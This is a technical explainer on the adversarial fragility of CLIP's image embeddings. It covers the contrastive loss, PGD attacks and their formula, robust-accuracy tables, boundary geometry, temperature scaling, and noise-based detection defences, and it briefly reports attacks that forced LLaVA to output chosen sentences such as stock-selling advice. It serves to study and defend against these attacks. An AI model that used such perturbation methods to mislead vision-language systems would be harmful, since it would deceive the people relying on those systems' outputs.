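# Why contrastive image-text embeddings are so easily moved by tiny perturbations

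## CLIP, zero-shot classification and small image perturbations

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns images into vectors, and the other does the same for short texts. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images with their captions, so that a picture and a sentence describing it get similar vectors. Users can therefore sort images into classes that nobody labelled for CLIP. They write one description per class, and CLIP assigns each image to the description with the most similar vector. Developers also use CLIP's image network in larger models, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about pictures.

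As with other image classifiers, a change to an image that is too small for a person to see can make CLIP fail. The change moves the image's vector so that a wrong description becomes the most similar one. An attacker can use such changes to reduce CLIP's accuracy on a standard test from 75% to zero. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks can fail like this, but they are much less certain why CLIP does and whether it is any worse than other networks.

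### How CLIP learns and how it classifies

The image encoder turns an image's pixel values into a vector of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector with the same number of entries. These vectors are called embeddings and are usually scaled to length 1, so that only their direction matters. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is then their dot product, a number between −1 and 1. Research on attacks often uses two of CLIP's several sizes, the small ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, and the last number is the width in pixels of the square patches the encoder cuts the image into.

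Training works on batches of image-caption pairs. The objective, a contrastive loss, rewards the encoders when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and when each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images. Write $v_n$ for the embedding of image $n$ and $t_n$ for the embedding of its caption. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss that Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, set out is

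$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,v_n\cdot t_n/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{\,v_n\cdot t_m/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\,v_n\cdot t_n/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{\,v_m\cdot t_n/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction compares an image with all the captions, and the second compares a caption with all the images. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a small difference in similarity matters. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) gives 0.01 as its typical value.

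A batch of three pairs shows what this does. The similarities below are invented, but the arithmetic is real.

| | "a dog on grass" | "a wolf in snow" | "a red bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| photo of the wolf | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| photo of the bicycle | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

For the dog photo, the wolf caption's similarity is only 0.02 below the correct caption's. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 increases that gap to 2, so after the exponential the dog caption gets 88% of the total and the wolf caption 12%. With a temperature of 1, the three captions would split the total almost evenly, at 35%, 34% and 31%. The batch loss averages six such terms, one for each row and column, and comes to about 0.04. Roughly half of that comes from the small gap between the dog and wolf captions for the dog photo. Training has to raise the similarities on the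 diagonal relative to the others to reduce the loss. The loss can become very low while the raw similarities stay fairly close together, because the low temperature magnifies their differences.

To classify, CLIP needs no further training, which is why people call it zero-shot classification. For each class $c$ the user writes a class prompt such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns it into an embedding $t_c$. CLIP then gives an image with embedding $v$ the label

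$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\; v\cdot t_c .$$

Many researchers write several prompts per class and average their embeddings. Zhang and colleagues use 80 templates, including "a good photo of" followed by the class name. The temperature does not affect which label is chosen, because dividing every similarity by the same number does not change their order. It only affects how confident the resulting probabilities look.

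Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust CLIP* that once the user has fixed the prompts, the text embeddings are constant, so the image encoder and those embeddings together form an ordinary image classifier. An attacker can use the same tools against it as against any other classifier.

### Budgets, attacks and robust accuracy

Without a limit, an attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. Attacks are usually limited by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Digital images store each pixel's red, green and blue values in steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by one step. CLIP's standard input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker may change them all. Schlarmann and colleagues describe perturbations of 2/255 as completely imperceptible,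 and think a person who looks closely could notice 4/255.

In a white-box attack, the attacker also knows the model. *VoteAlign* (2026), which proposes a detector for perturbed images, states the usual assumptions that the attacker has CLIP's architecture and parameters and can compute its outputs and its gradients with respect to the input. The gradient is important because it gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that increases the classifier's error fastest.

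Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses that information in small steps. Each step moves every pixel value a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss on the correct label $y$, and then clips any value that has left the budget. In the notation of Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, slightly simplified,

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left[x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L\big(x^{(i)},y\big)\right],$$

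where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ does the clipping. Only the sign of the gradient enters. The budget limits each pixel value separately, so there is no saving in moving some of them less than others. Researchers typically run between 10 and 100 steps.

AutoAttack, a standard suite from 2020, runs several attacks on the same image and counts the image as broken if any attack succeeds. The first two attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different loss functions, so poor tuning is less likely to make a model look safer than it is.

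OpenAI published CLIP's weights, so attackers have white-box access to the image encoder in any model that uses it frozen. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed images to attack OpenFlamingo, then tested them on LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same image encoder. LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. They also attacked LLaVA directly at 2/255, with 10,000 steps per image. For each of six target sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, they made LLaVA output the sentence on all 25 images.

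Robust accuracy, the standard measure of the damage, is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is only an upper bound, because someone may find a better attack, and the bound can be loose. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that its defended version of CLIP kept 85.2% accuracy on pictures of pets when PGD ran once, but 54.9% when PGD could restart eight times. Zhang and colleagues reported 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255 for their defence, but they state that their setup hid gradients from the attack, so the test was not a genuine one. Low figures are much safer to rely on, because if a short attack already brings a model's accuracy to zero, a stronger attack cannot change the result.

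### How far accuracy falls

Most of the figures for the original CLIP are of this safe kind. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked ViT-L/14 with the first two AutoAttack methods, 100 steps each, at 2/255 and 4/255, but did not test 1/255. The most recent figures for 1/255 come from *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026), which used 10 steps of PGD on the smaller ViT-B/32. That paper gives no ImageNet result for the undefended model, so the one in the table comes from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025), which also used 10 steps on the same model.

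| Dataset | Classes | ViT-B/32, clean | ViT-B/32, 1/255 | ViT-L/14, clean | ViT-L/14, 2/255 | ViT-L/14, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 1,000 | 59.7% | 1.2% | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles) | 10 | 85.1% | 0.7% | 95.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| STL-10 (similar classes, sharper pictures) | 10 | 96.4% | 11.1% | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
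| EuroSAT (satellite images of land use) | 10 | 42.6% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A robust accuracy of zero is worse than chance, since picking one of CIFAR-10's ten labels at random would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy can fall below chance because the attacker knows the correct label and perturbs the image to move the model's prediction away from it.

Having few, clearly different classes helps very little. CLIP classifies almost all STL-10 images correctly, with classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, but changing each pixel value by one brightness step (1/255) removes most of that accuracy, and two steps reduce the larger model's accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, which has nearly the same classes, accuracy at 1/255 is even lower. Across twelve datasets, Malik and colleagues measured an average accuracy for the smaller model of 3.4% at 1/255 and 0.07% at 4/255.

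The figures at 1/255 warrant some care. Dong and colleagues attacked the same ViT-B/32 at the same budget, with 20 steps of PGD where Malik and colleagues used 10, and still left CLIP with 38.5% accuracy on STL-10 and 10.6% on CIFAR-10. More steps should have made the attack stronger. The implementations presumably differ, and perhaps the image preparation does too, since the clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 are also a few points apart (88.6% against 85.1%). On ImageNet the results are nearly the same, at 1.5% and 1.2%. Both sets of results show CLIP breaking at 1/255 on most datasets, but they differ in how completely it breaks on the easiest ones.

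Small perturbations reduce CLIP's accuracy far more when an attacker chooses them than when they are random. Xing and colleagues also added random noise of up to 4/255 to clean images from 16 datasets, and average accuracy went from 61.5% to 61.6%. A PGD attack with the same limit reduced it to 0.09%. Any explanation of CLIP's fragility therefore has to account for why almost all small changes have little effect, while changes in a few easily found directions make the model fail.

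It is hard to say whether newer encoders of the same type behave like this. The best-known successors are Google's SigLIP models, whose loss is computed on each image-text pair separately instead of by comparing the pair with the rest of the batch. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found SigLIP 2 more accurate than CLIP in nearly all of its tests on difficult natural images and misleading text, but none of those tests used a gradient-based pixel attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also used no such attack when it compared CLIP-style models trained on different datasets. It found the MetaCLIP models almost twice as vulnerable as EVA02 and DFN to changes in hue and brightness, but DFN did worse than one of the MetaCLIP models when overlaid shapes hid much of the picture.

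Doing well on unusual photographs and resisting attacks are evidently different abilities, so SigLIP's good results don't show that it is robust to small perturbations. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* also tested a version of CLIP designed for robustness, and it did worse than the original on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. An undefended SigLIP model's accuracy would probably also fall close to zero at 2/255 or 4/255, as it does for ordinary classifiers, but this is a guess.

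### Two questions and five explanations

Zhang and colleagues compare CLIP with a WideResNet-50, a conventional network that has no text encoder and was trained on ImageNet with human labels. On clean images, CLIP scores 74.9% and the WideResNet-50 scores 76.5%. Both score 0.0% under perturbations of size 4/255. On CIFAR-10, CLIP and another label-trained network both score 0.0% at 8/255.

This splits the subject into two questions. The first is why small perturbations fool image networks at all. The second is whether CLIP is more fragile than a comparable network trained on labels and, if so, why. The zero scores are not enough to answer either question, but they do show that the failure doesn't require CLIP's text encoder or contrastive loss, because the WideResNet fails without them. Two models that both score zero at a budget of 4/255 may still differ in how small a perturbation it takes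 to get them there. Detecting such a difference requires smaller budgets or a direct measurement of how far the embeddings move.

Researchers have offered five explanations for CLIP's case:

- Cosine similarity compares only the directions of embeddings, so a small turn of the image embedding may be enough to change which class prompt is nearest.
- The class prompts have embeddings close to one another, so the correct class wins by a small margin that is easy to overturn.
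- Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space (the modality gap), which may leave an image at a similar distance from every prompt.
- An image has so many pixel values that a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the output.
- The contrastive loss compares images with captions and never penalizes an encoder whose output jumps when the image changes slightly.

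The fourth would apply to any image network. The modality gap can matter only for models that embed two kinds of input. The others partly apply to label-trained classifiers, which also have margins between their classes and are not ordinarily trained to avoid sudden jumps.

All five explanations start from something true or at least plausible about CLIP. CLIP has a modality gap and is fragile, but this does not show that the gap causes the fragility. A cause counts as supported when changing it alone changes robust accuracy. The gap would meet this standard if moving the image and text regions closer together, with the rest of the model unchanged, made a strong attack succeed less often. Results from other networks, or from blur and random noise, are weaker evidence, because one kind of robustness often fails to carry over to another. A geometric argument that nobody has tested on an attacked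 model remains a conjecture.

Few experiments separate the possible causes that clearly. Schlarmann and colleagues list a CLIP encoder that, after further training on perturbed images, keeps 44.3% accuracy on ImageNet under perturbations of 4/255, so the zeros in the table are not inevitable. But that training altered the whole encoder, changing both the margins and how much the embeddings move, so it is hard to say which change made the encoder more robust.

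## How a moved embedding changes the label, and what cosine similarity contributes

A perturbation changes CLIP's label when it moves the image embedding far enough in the right direction. The distance required depends on where the embedding lies relative to the class prompts, while the encoder determines how far an attacker can push it. The calculation below treats these two distances separately and shows that cosine similarity can contribute much less to the fragility than one might expect.

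### The condition for a changed label

Let $z$ be the image embedding, $t_i$ the embedding of the correct class prompt and $t_j$ that of a wrong one, all of length 1. CLIP prefers the correct prompt as long as $z\cdot t_i$ is larger than $z\cdot t_j$, which is the same as

$$z\cdot(t_i-t_j)>0 .$$

The left side is the margin between the two classes, and the label flips when it changes sign. The points where it equals zero form a flat boundary through the origin, at right angles to $t_i-t_j$. The distance from $z$ to that boundary is

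$$d=\frac{z\cdot(t_i-t_j)}{\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert},$$

the margin divided by the distance between the two prompt embeddings. (This is the straight-line distance. The moved embedding must also have length 1, so its real path is slightly longer, but at the distances that matter here the difference is negligible.)

Suppose an image has a margin of 0.01. If the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.76, they lie $\sqrt{2-2\times 0.76}\approx 0.69$ apart, and the image embedding is about 0.014 from the boundary. If the prompts are at right angles, they lie 1.41 apart, and the embedding is about 0.007 from the boundary. The embedding reaches the boundary after rotating about 0.8 degrees in the first case and 0.4 degrees in the second.

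At an equal margin, the label is harder to flip when the two prompts have similar embeddings, because moving the image embedding then changes both similarities by nearly the same amount. The margin alone is therefore a poor measure of how robust an image is. Labels with similar prompts can still be easy to flip, because such prompts also tend to produce small margins. The margin can't exceed the distance between the prompt embeddings.

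With more than two classes, the attacker can target the closest boundary, which may not be the one with the runner-up. Suppose the runner-up trails by 0.010 and its prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the correct prompt, while a third class trails by 0.012 and its prompt is orthogonal to the correct one. The boundary with the third class is then only 0.008 away, compared with 0.014 for the runner-up.

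### From the embedding back to the pixels

An attacker controls pixels and can only move the embedding through the encoder. Write $m(x)$ for the margin of an image with pixel values $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the margin becomes roughly $m(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x m(x)$. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best to change every value by the full ε, in whichever direction lowers the margin. The margin then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, known as the L1 norm of the gradient. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, prove the general version of this for other kinds of budget. The smallest budget that flips the label is therefore about

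$$\varepsilon^{*}\approx\frac{m(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1}.$$

For a margin of 0.01 and a budget of 1/255, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, the L1 norm must reach 2.55. That is an average of 0.000017 for each of CLIP's 150,528 pixel values.

The formula is only a first-order estimate. The gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. If the gradient grows along the way, a smaller budget than the formula gives is enough to change the label.

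Dividing the top and bottom by the distance between the prompts gives a more useful form:

$$\varepsilon^{*}\approx\frac{d}{\lVert\nabla_x (z\cdot n)\rVert_1},\qquad n=\frac{t_i-t_j}{\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert}.$$

The numerator is the distance to the boundary, and the denominator is how far the attacker can move the embedding toward it per unit of budget.

The five explanations act on different parts of this fraction. Small margins between class prompts reduce the numerator. A high input dimension could enlarge the denominator, since it is a sum over pixels. Contrastive training could also leave the denominator large, because nothing in the loss directly keeps that gradient small. The modality gap would have to act mainly on the numerator, by placing images badly relative to the prompts. Cosine similarity scales the encoder's output to length 1, which affects both the numerator and the denominator.

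### A vector shared by all prompts cancels

Class prompts have a lot in common. They are all short English phrases, most of them start with the same words, and their embeddings all lie in the text region of the space. It is tempting to think that this common part matters for robustness. But suppose someone adds the same vector $c$ to every prompt embedding. Then

$$z\cdot\big[(t_i+c)-(t_j+c)\big]=z\cdot(t_i-t_j).$$

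Every similarity score changes by the same amount, $z\cdot c$, so the ranking of the prompts does not change. This holds for any $z$, including the embedding of an attacked image.

The shared vector also leaves the attack unchanged. PGD usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, the standard classification loss. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that adding the same number to all of a classifier's scores doesn't change this loss. PGD therefore computes the same gradients and produces the same perturbed image with or without the shared vector.

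The absolute level of the similarities is therefore not a measure of fragility. If an image scores 0.25 with the correct prompt and 0.24 with a wrong one, adding $c = 0.5$ to every similarity changes the scores to 0.75 and 0.74 without moving the boundary.

The same argument limits how the modality gap can affect robust accuracy. If the gap were a constant offset, shifting all the prompts toward the images by that offset would close it without changing robust accuracy. Any effect of closing the gap would have to come from something other than a common shift of the prompts. For example, scaling the shifted prompts back to length 1 can change labels because it shortens some prompts more than others. Shifting the image embeddings instead of the prompts adds $c\cdot(t_i-t_j)$ to the margin, which favours some classes over others.

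### What normalization discards

The case against cosine similarity is that it depends only on direction. Before CLIP compares an image with the prompts, it divides the encoder's raw output $r$ by its length, $z=r/\lVert r\rVert$. This discards the length, which carries some information. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that the longest embeddings in MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, belong to odd captions such as "I am not sure what this image is".

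The length of the image embedding doesn't affect classification. Without normalization, the score for class $c$ would be $r\cdot t_c=\lVert r\rVert\,(z\cdot t_c)$, so every class's score would be multiplied by the same positive number. Pang and colleagues make the same observation about ordinary classifiers whose last layer has no constant term. Removing image normalization from a finished CLIP model would leave each image's label unchanged, and the same perturbed images would fool it.

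Many other measures of similarity also give the same label as cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so the prompt with the smallest distance also has the highest cosine similarity. Ranking the prompts by angle gives the same order. Hyperbolic distance, which is measured in a curved space that widens exponentially away from its centre, also depends only on the angle if all the embeddings have the same length. This follows from the formula that Dong and colleagues derive for their hyperbolic version of CLIP.

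Replacing cosine similarity on a finished encoder can therefore matter only if the new measure uses the embeddings' lengths. Euclidean distance between unnormalized embeddings does, because it gives each class a fixed penalty that depends on the length of its prompt embedding. There seems to be no published experiment that makes this replacement on a fixed CLIP encoder and then attacks the new rule. *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) comes fairly close by using optimal transport, a way of comparing whole sets of vectors, in CLIP's zero-shot classification. But its method also tries to correct the distortion caused by the attack, so a gain in accuracy would not isolate the effect of dropping the cosine rule.

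### Temperature and badly scaled attacks

CLIP's temperature τ doesn't affect which label wins or how large a perturbation the attacker needs. In the formula for $\varepsilon^{*}$, the margin and its gradient are both multiplied by 1/τ, which cancels. *Minimally Distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) states the general rule that rescaling a classifier's scores changes neither its decisions nor which perturbed images fool it.

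Temperature can still affect whether an attack finds those images. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum,

$$\nabla_x L=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{c\neq y}p_c\,\nabla_x\big(z\cdot t_c-z\cdot t_y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to wrong class $c$. When the temperature is very low compared with the differences between scores, the correct class gets almost all the probability and every weight approaches zero. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm, but one that the computer rounds to exactly zero gives it no direction to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier. Its gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work much better.

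CLIP's class probabilities are unlikely to round to zero. At a temperature of 0.01, a margin of 0.01 between two cosine similarities becomes a difference of 1 between their logits, and with only two classes the wrong one still gets 27% of the probability. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability to zero only when the logits differ by about 100, which would take a gap of 1 between the cosine similarities.

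Attacking CLIP at too high a temperature is an easier mistake to make. With τ set to 1, the probabilities are nearly equal, so the attack pushes the image toward all the wrong classes at once instead of toward the nearest boundary. On ImageNet, most of the gradient then comes from classes that have no chance of becoming the top prediction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) attacked a defended model that had looked robust under ordinary PGD. It multiplied the model's scores by 10 inside the attack, which gave a stronger gradient that got past the defence. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) also found that a model's accuracy under PGD changes clearly when its scores are multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1,000.

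A missing temperature may explain part of the disagreement over CLIP's accuracy at 1/255. The formula that Dong and colleagues print for CLIP's probabilities doesn't include one. If their attack used the formula as printed, it would have been weaker than it could have been, which would fit the fact that CLIP kept much more accuracy on STL-10 under their attack than under Malik and colleagues' attack. This is a guess, since the code Dong and colleagues ran may well differ from the formula.

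AutoAttack avoids the problem with a second loss function. It divides the correct class's lead by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so any rescaling cancels out. Bad scaling only makes a model look more robust, so it can't explain the zeros at 2/255 and 4/255.

The temperature used during training, however, helps determine what the encoder learns. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that high training temperatures make ordinary classifiers much more robust to gradient-based attacks. But a network trained at a high temperature may learn larger scores to compensate, and its gradients could then vanish when it is attacked at a temperature of 1, as they did for Croce and Hein. The result should therefore be checked with attacks that rescale the scores.

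### Normalized outputs in adversarial training

Pang and colleagues found that normalizing a network's output makes it easier to train the network to resist attacks, which suggests that comparing directions is not dangerous in itself. Their method, hypersphere embedding, scales both the network's final features and its class vectors to length 1, so that the scores become cosine similarities, as in CLIP. During training it also subtracts 0.2 from the correct class's cosine, which forces the network to score that class above the others by a wider margin.

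They added this to the adversarial training of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the network's robust accuracy under several attacks.

| Attack | Standard outputs | Hypersphere embedding |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 53.97% | 59.36% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 51.63% | 57.59% |
| PGD, 20 steps, using the training loss | – | 55.25% |
| PGD, 500 steps, using the training loss | – | 52.54% |
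| FAB (unaffected by the scale of the scores) | 51.23% | 54.45% |

Most of the apparent gain of five or six percentage points in the first two rows came from a badly scaled attack. Pang and colleagues had multiplied the cosines by 15 in training, but the attack used plain cosines between −1 and 1, which amounts to a temperature of 1. When they gave the attack the training loss, including the factor of 15, the gain shrank to about one point.

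Their test of the separate parts probably has the same problem. Under 20 steps of PGD, normalizing only the features gave 54.5% and normalizing only the class vectors gave 53.9%, about the same as no normalization. Normalizing both gave 59.0%. The jump appears when the scores become plain cosines, which is also when an attack without the scaling factor would be weakest.

The remaining benefit is small and inconsistent. With TRADES, another form of adversarial training, hypersphere embedding barely changed accuracy under FAB (53.6% before, 53.5% after). On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 31.4% to 39.9% under 50 steps of PGD at 4/255, but this gain may be inflated too, because the check with the training loss was on CIFAR-10. Normalization at least did no damage, and later work such as *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations*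 (2023) kept it in the defence.

One of their experiments does show normalization helping the attacker. They attacked an ordinary network with no normalization or adversarial training. Two steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.4%, but when they normalized the features inside the attack, two steps reduced it to 33.8%. Without normalization, part of each step changes the length of the feature vector, which cannot change the label. An attacker who computes gradients through CLIP's own normalization gets this benefit automatically. CLIP may therefore take fewer steps to break than it would with raw dot products, though the perturbation needed is the same size.

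These networks learned from labels and from perturbed images, so the results apply only loosely to the original CLIP. More direct evidence comes from the retrained CLIP encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues list, which is much more robust than the original but still classifies by cosine similarity. A model can therefore classify this way and still be quite robust.

### Training with a different similarity

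Training with cosine similarity could still produce a more fragile encoder than training with another similarity measure would. To test this, one could train several CLIP models that differ only in their similarity measure and attack them all.

*Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (Chou and Alam, 2024) compares small CLIP-style models trained with cosine similarity, angles, Euclidean distance and hyperbolic distance. Cosines and angles worked equally well. In the main comparison, the Euclidean model reached 35.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, the cosine model 34.7% and the hyperbolic model 33.8%. CLIP evidently doesn't need cosine similarity to work. These scores are for unperturbed images, so they don't show whether the similarity measure affects fragility. The Euclidean model also had an extra term in its loss and lacked one of the usual layers, so the comparison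 doesn't fully isolate the effect of the similarity measure.

The closest experiment with an actual pixel attack uses a model trained only on images. In *Hyperbolic Contrastive Learning*, Yue, Lin and colleagues (2023) replaced the cosine similarity in SimCLR with hyperbolic distance and trained on CIFAR-10. SimCLR trains an image encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same picture. Under a white-box attack, the original had 0.0% accuracy and the hyperbolic version had 0.09%. With adversarial training, an existing cosine-based method reached 26.6% and the hyperbolic method reached 29.9%.

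Without adversarial training, the swap did practically nothing. It was also a smaller change than it sounds, because Yue and colleagues scaled the embeddings to length 1 before mapping them into hyperbolic space. Accuracy on clean images fell when they skipped this step. Hyperbolic distance between embeddings of equal length depends only on the angle between them, so the swap changed how strongly the loss reacts to different angles, but the loss still compared only directions. The labels came from a separate linear classifier that they trained on top of the encoder, so cosine similarity played no part in choosing them, yet the original model's accuracy still fell to zero.

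The three-point gain with adversarial training is harder to interpret. *Adversarial Attacks on Hyperbolic Networks* (2024) notes that earlier tests of fully hyperbolic networks used attacks designed for flat space, which may make these networks look more robust than they are. Yue and colleagues' encoder is ordinary except for its hyperbolic output, so this warning applies less directly to it.

Dong and colleagues report the only result here from using hyperbolic distance on CLIP itself. Their fine-tuned model averaged 44.3% robust accuracy over 15 datasets at a perturbation size of 1/255, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method they tested. Even if the 0.4-point difference is real, we can't attribute it to the distance measure, because they also trained on a hierarchy of broader classes, perturbed the text embeddings and added other terms to the loss.

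### The off-center shells

Cosine similarity might still matter because of where CLIP's embeddings lie before normalization. Levi and Gilboa examined the raw embeddings that ViT-B/32 gives to the images and captions in the MS-COCO validation set. They found that the image embeddings lie close to the surface of a stretched and tilted ellipsoid, and the text embeddings lie close to the surface of another. Neither ellipsoid is centred at the origin. If the embeddings were spread evenly around the origin, their directions would cover the whole sphere.

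Image embeddings lie about 7.6 from their mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.44. The mean is offset from the origin by 0.94 times that 7.6 distance. For text, the ratio is 1.03. An offset this large is enough to give two unrelated images a cosine similarity of roughly 0.47, so the embeddings' directions crowd into one part of the sphere.

Levi and Gilboa attribute the shape to the contrastive loss. Training treats every other caption in a batch as wrong for a given image, although some of them may describe it well. For common scenes, the model can therefore lower its loss by distinguishing less sharply between captions. It can do this by placing embeddings close to the mean direction, where they are moderately similar to everything. Levi and Gilboa found ordinary scenes and phrases near the mean and unusual ones further away. When they shifted the image embeddings toward or away from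 the origin, the loss was lowest close to where CLIP had put them.

The label-flip condition gives little support to the idea that crowded directions make attacks easier because a tiny turn reaches another class. The mean of the prompt embeddings cancels out of this condition. The mean of the image embeddings adds a fixed amount to each class's score, which may put some classes at a disadvantage but doesn't make the encoder more sensitive to pixel changes. This offset also lengthens the raw vectors from about 7.6 to about 10.4, so the same movement turns them by a smaller angle, but that doesn't protect the label because the margins shrink in the same proportion.

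Levi and Gilboa did not attack any images, so their work establishes the shape of the embeddings but not a link to fragility. They remark that on a sphere centered at the origin, small changes to an embedding cause large changes in cosine distance, and that moving the sphere away from the origin reduces this effect. If this is right, the off-center shells would help slightly against attacks. A first test would be to compare the smallest successful attack budget for images close to the mean with that for images far from it, using images equally far from the decision boundary.

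## How far image embeddings move under random noise and under attack

The perturbation size needed to change a label depends on how far the image embedding is from the decision boundary and how far small pixel changes can move it. Most measurements of that movement come from papers proposing defences that repair an image just before CLIP classifies it. The defences are of doubtful value, but any explanation of CLIP's fragility has to fit the measurements.

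### Random noise and "false stability"

Xing and colleagues add random noise $n$ to an image $x$, drawing the change to each pixel value evenly from the range between −ε and ε. They then compute

$$\tau=\frac{\lVert f(x+n)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert},$$

where $f(x)$ is the image encoder's output before it is scaled to length 1. (This τ has nothing to do with the temperature.) A ratio of 0.2 means that the noise moved the output by a fifth of its length. If the length itself stays the same, that is a turn of about 11.5 degrees. They averaged the ratio over 100 images from each of 16 datasets, using both the clean images and copies attacked with PGD at 1/255.

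Under random noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, the embeddings of attacked images move less than those of clean images. As the noise gets stronger, the movement grows steadily for clean images, but for attacked images it stays small at first and then rises steeply. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability".

Their defence relies on it. It adds noise of up to 4/255 to every incoming image and measures the ratio. If the ratio is below a threshold, the defence treats the image as attacked and "counterattacks": it takes two gradient steps, again within 4/255, that push the embedding as far as possible from where it was. Otherwise CLIP simply classifies the noisy image. Xing and colleagues varied the threshold, with these average accuracies over the 16 datasets:

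| Counterattack if the ratio is below | Attacked images (1/255) | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| never (noise only) | 3.9% | 61.6% |
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 61.6% |
| 0.10 | 18.1% | 61.5% |
| 0.15 | 31.8% | 61.0% |
| 0.20 | 39.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 42.6% | 57.3% |
| 0.30 | 43.9% | 54.2% |
| 0.40 | 44.5% | 47.8% |

These accuracies give a rough estimate of the ratios because counterattacks help attacked images and harm clean ones, so accuracy changes most at the thresholds where many images start to qualify. Attacked images get half of their total accuracy gain by a threshold of about 0.12, and clean images get half of their total loss by about 0.29. A typical attacked embedding therefore seems to move by around 12% of its length under this noise, and a typical clean one by nearly 30%. This estimate assumes that the effect of a counterattack on an image doesn't depend much on the image's ratio.

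The ratios also vary between datasets. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy at a threshold of 0.2 is 81.18%, the same as with noise alone, so almost all clean image embeddings must move by at least a fifth of their length. On ImageNet, the same threshold lowers clean accuracy by ten points, so many clean embeddings must move by less than a fifth of their length.

### Why attacked images might move less

For small noise, the encoder is close to linear, and its average squared movement is

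$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+n)-f(x)\rVert^2\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\sum_{j,i}\left(\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 .$$

The sum runs over every output number $j$ and every pixel value $i$. False stability means that this sum, divided by the squared length of the output, is smaller at attacked images than at clean ones. So PGD tends to end at images where the encoder is less sensitive to pixel changes overall.

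Xing and colleagues do not adequately explain why random noise moves attacked images less than clean ones. They argue that PGD follows the directions in which the encoder reacts most strongly, and that random noise barely affects the attacked image because it has only a tiny component along those directions. But random noise has an equally tiny component along the most sensitive directions of a clean image, so their argument only explains why noise is a poor attack in general.

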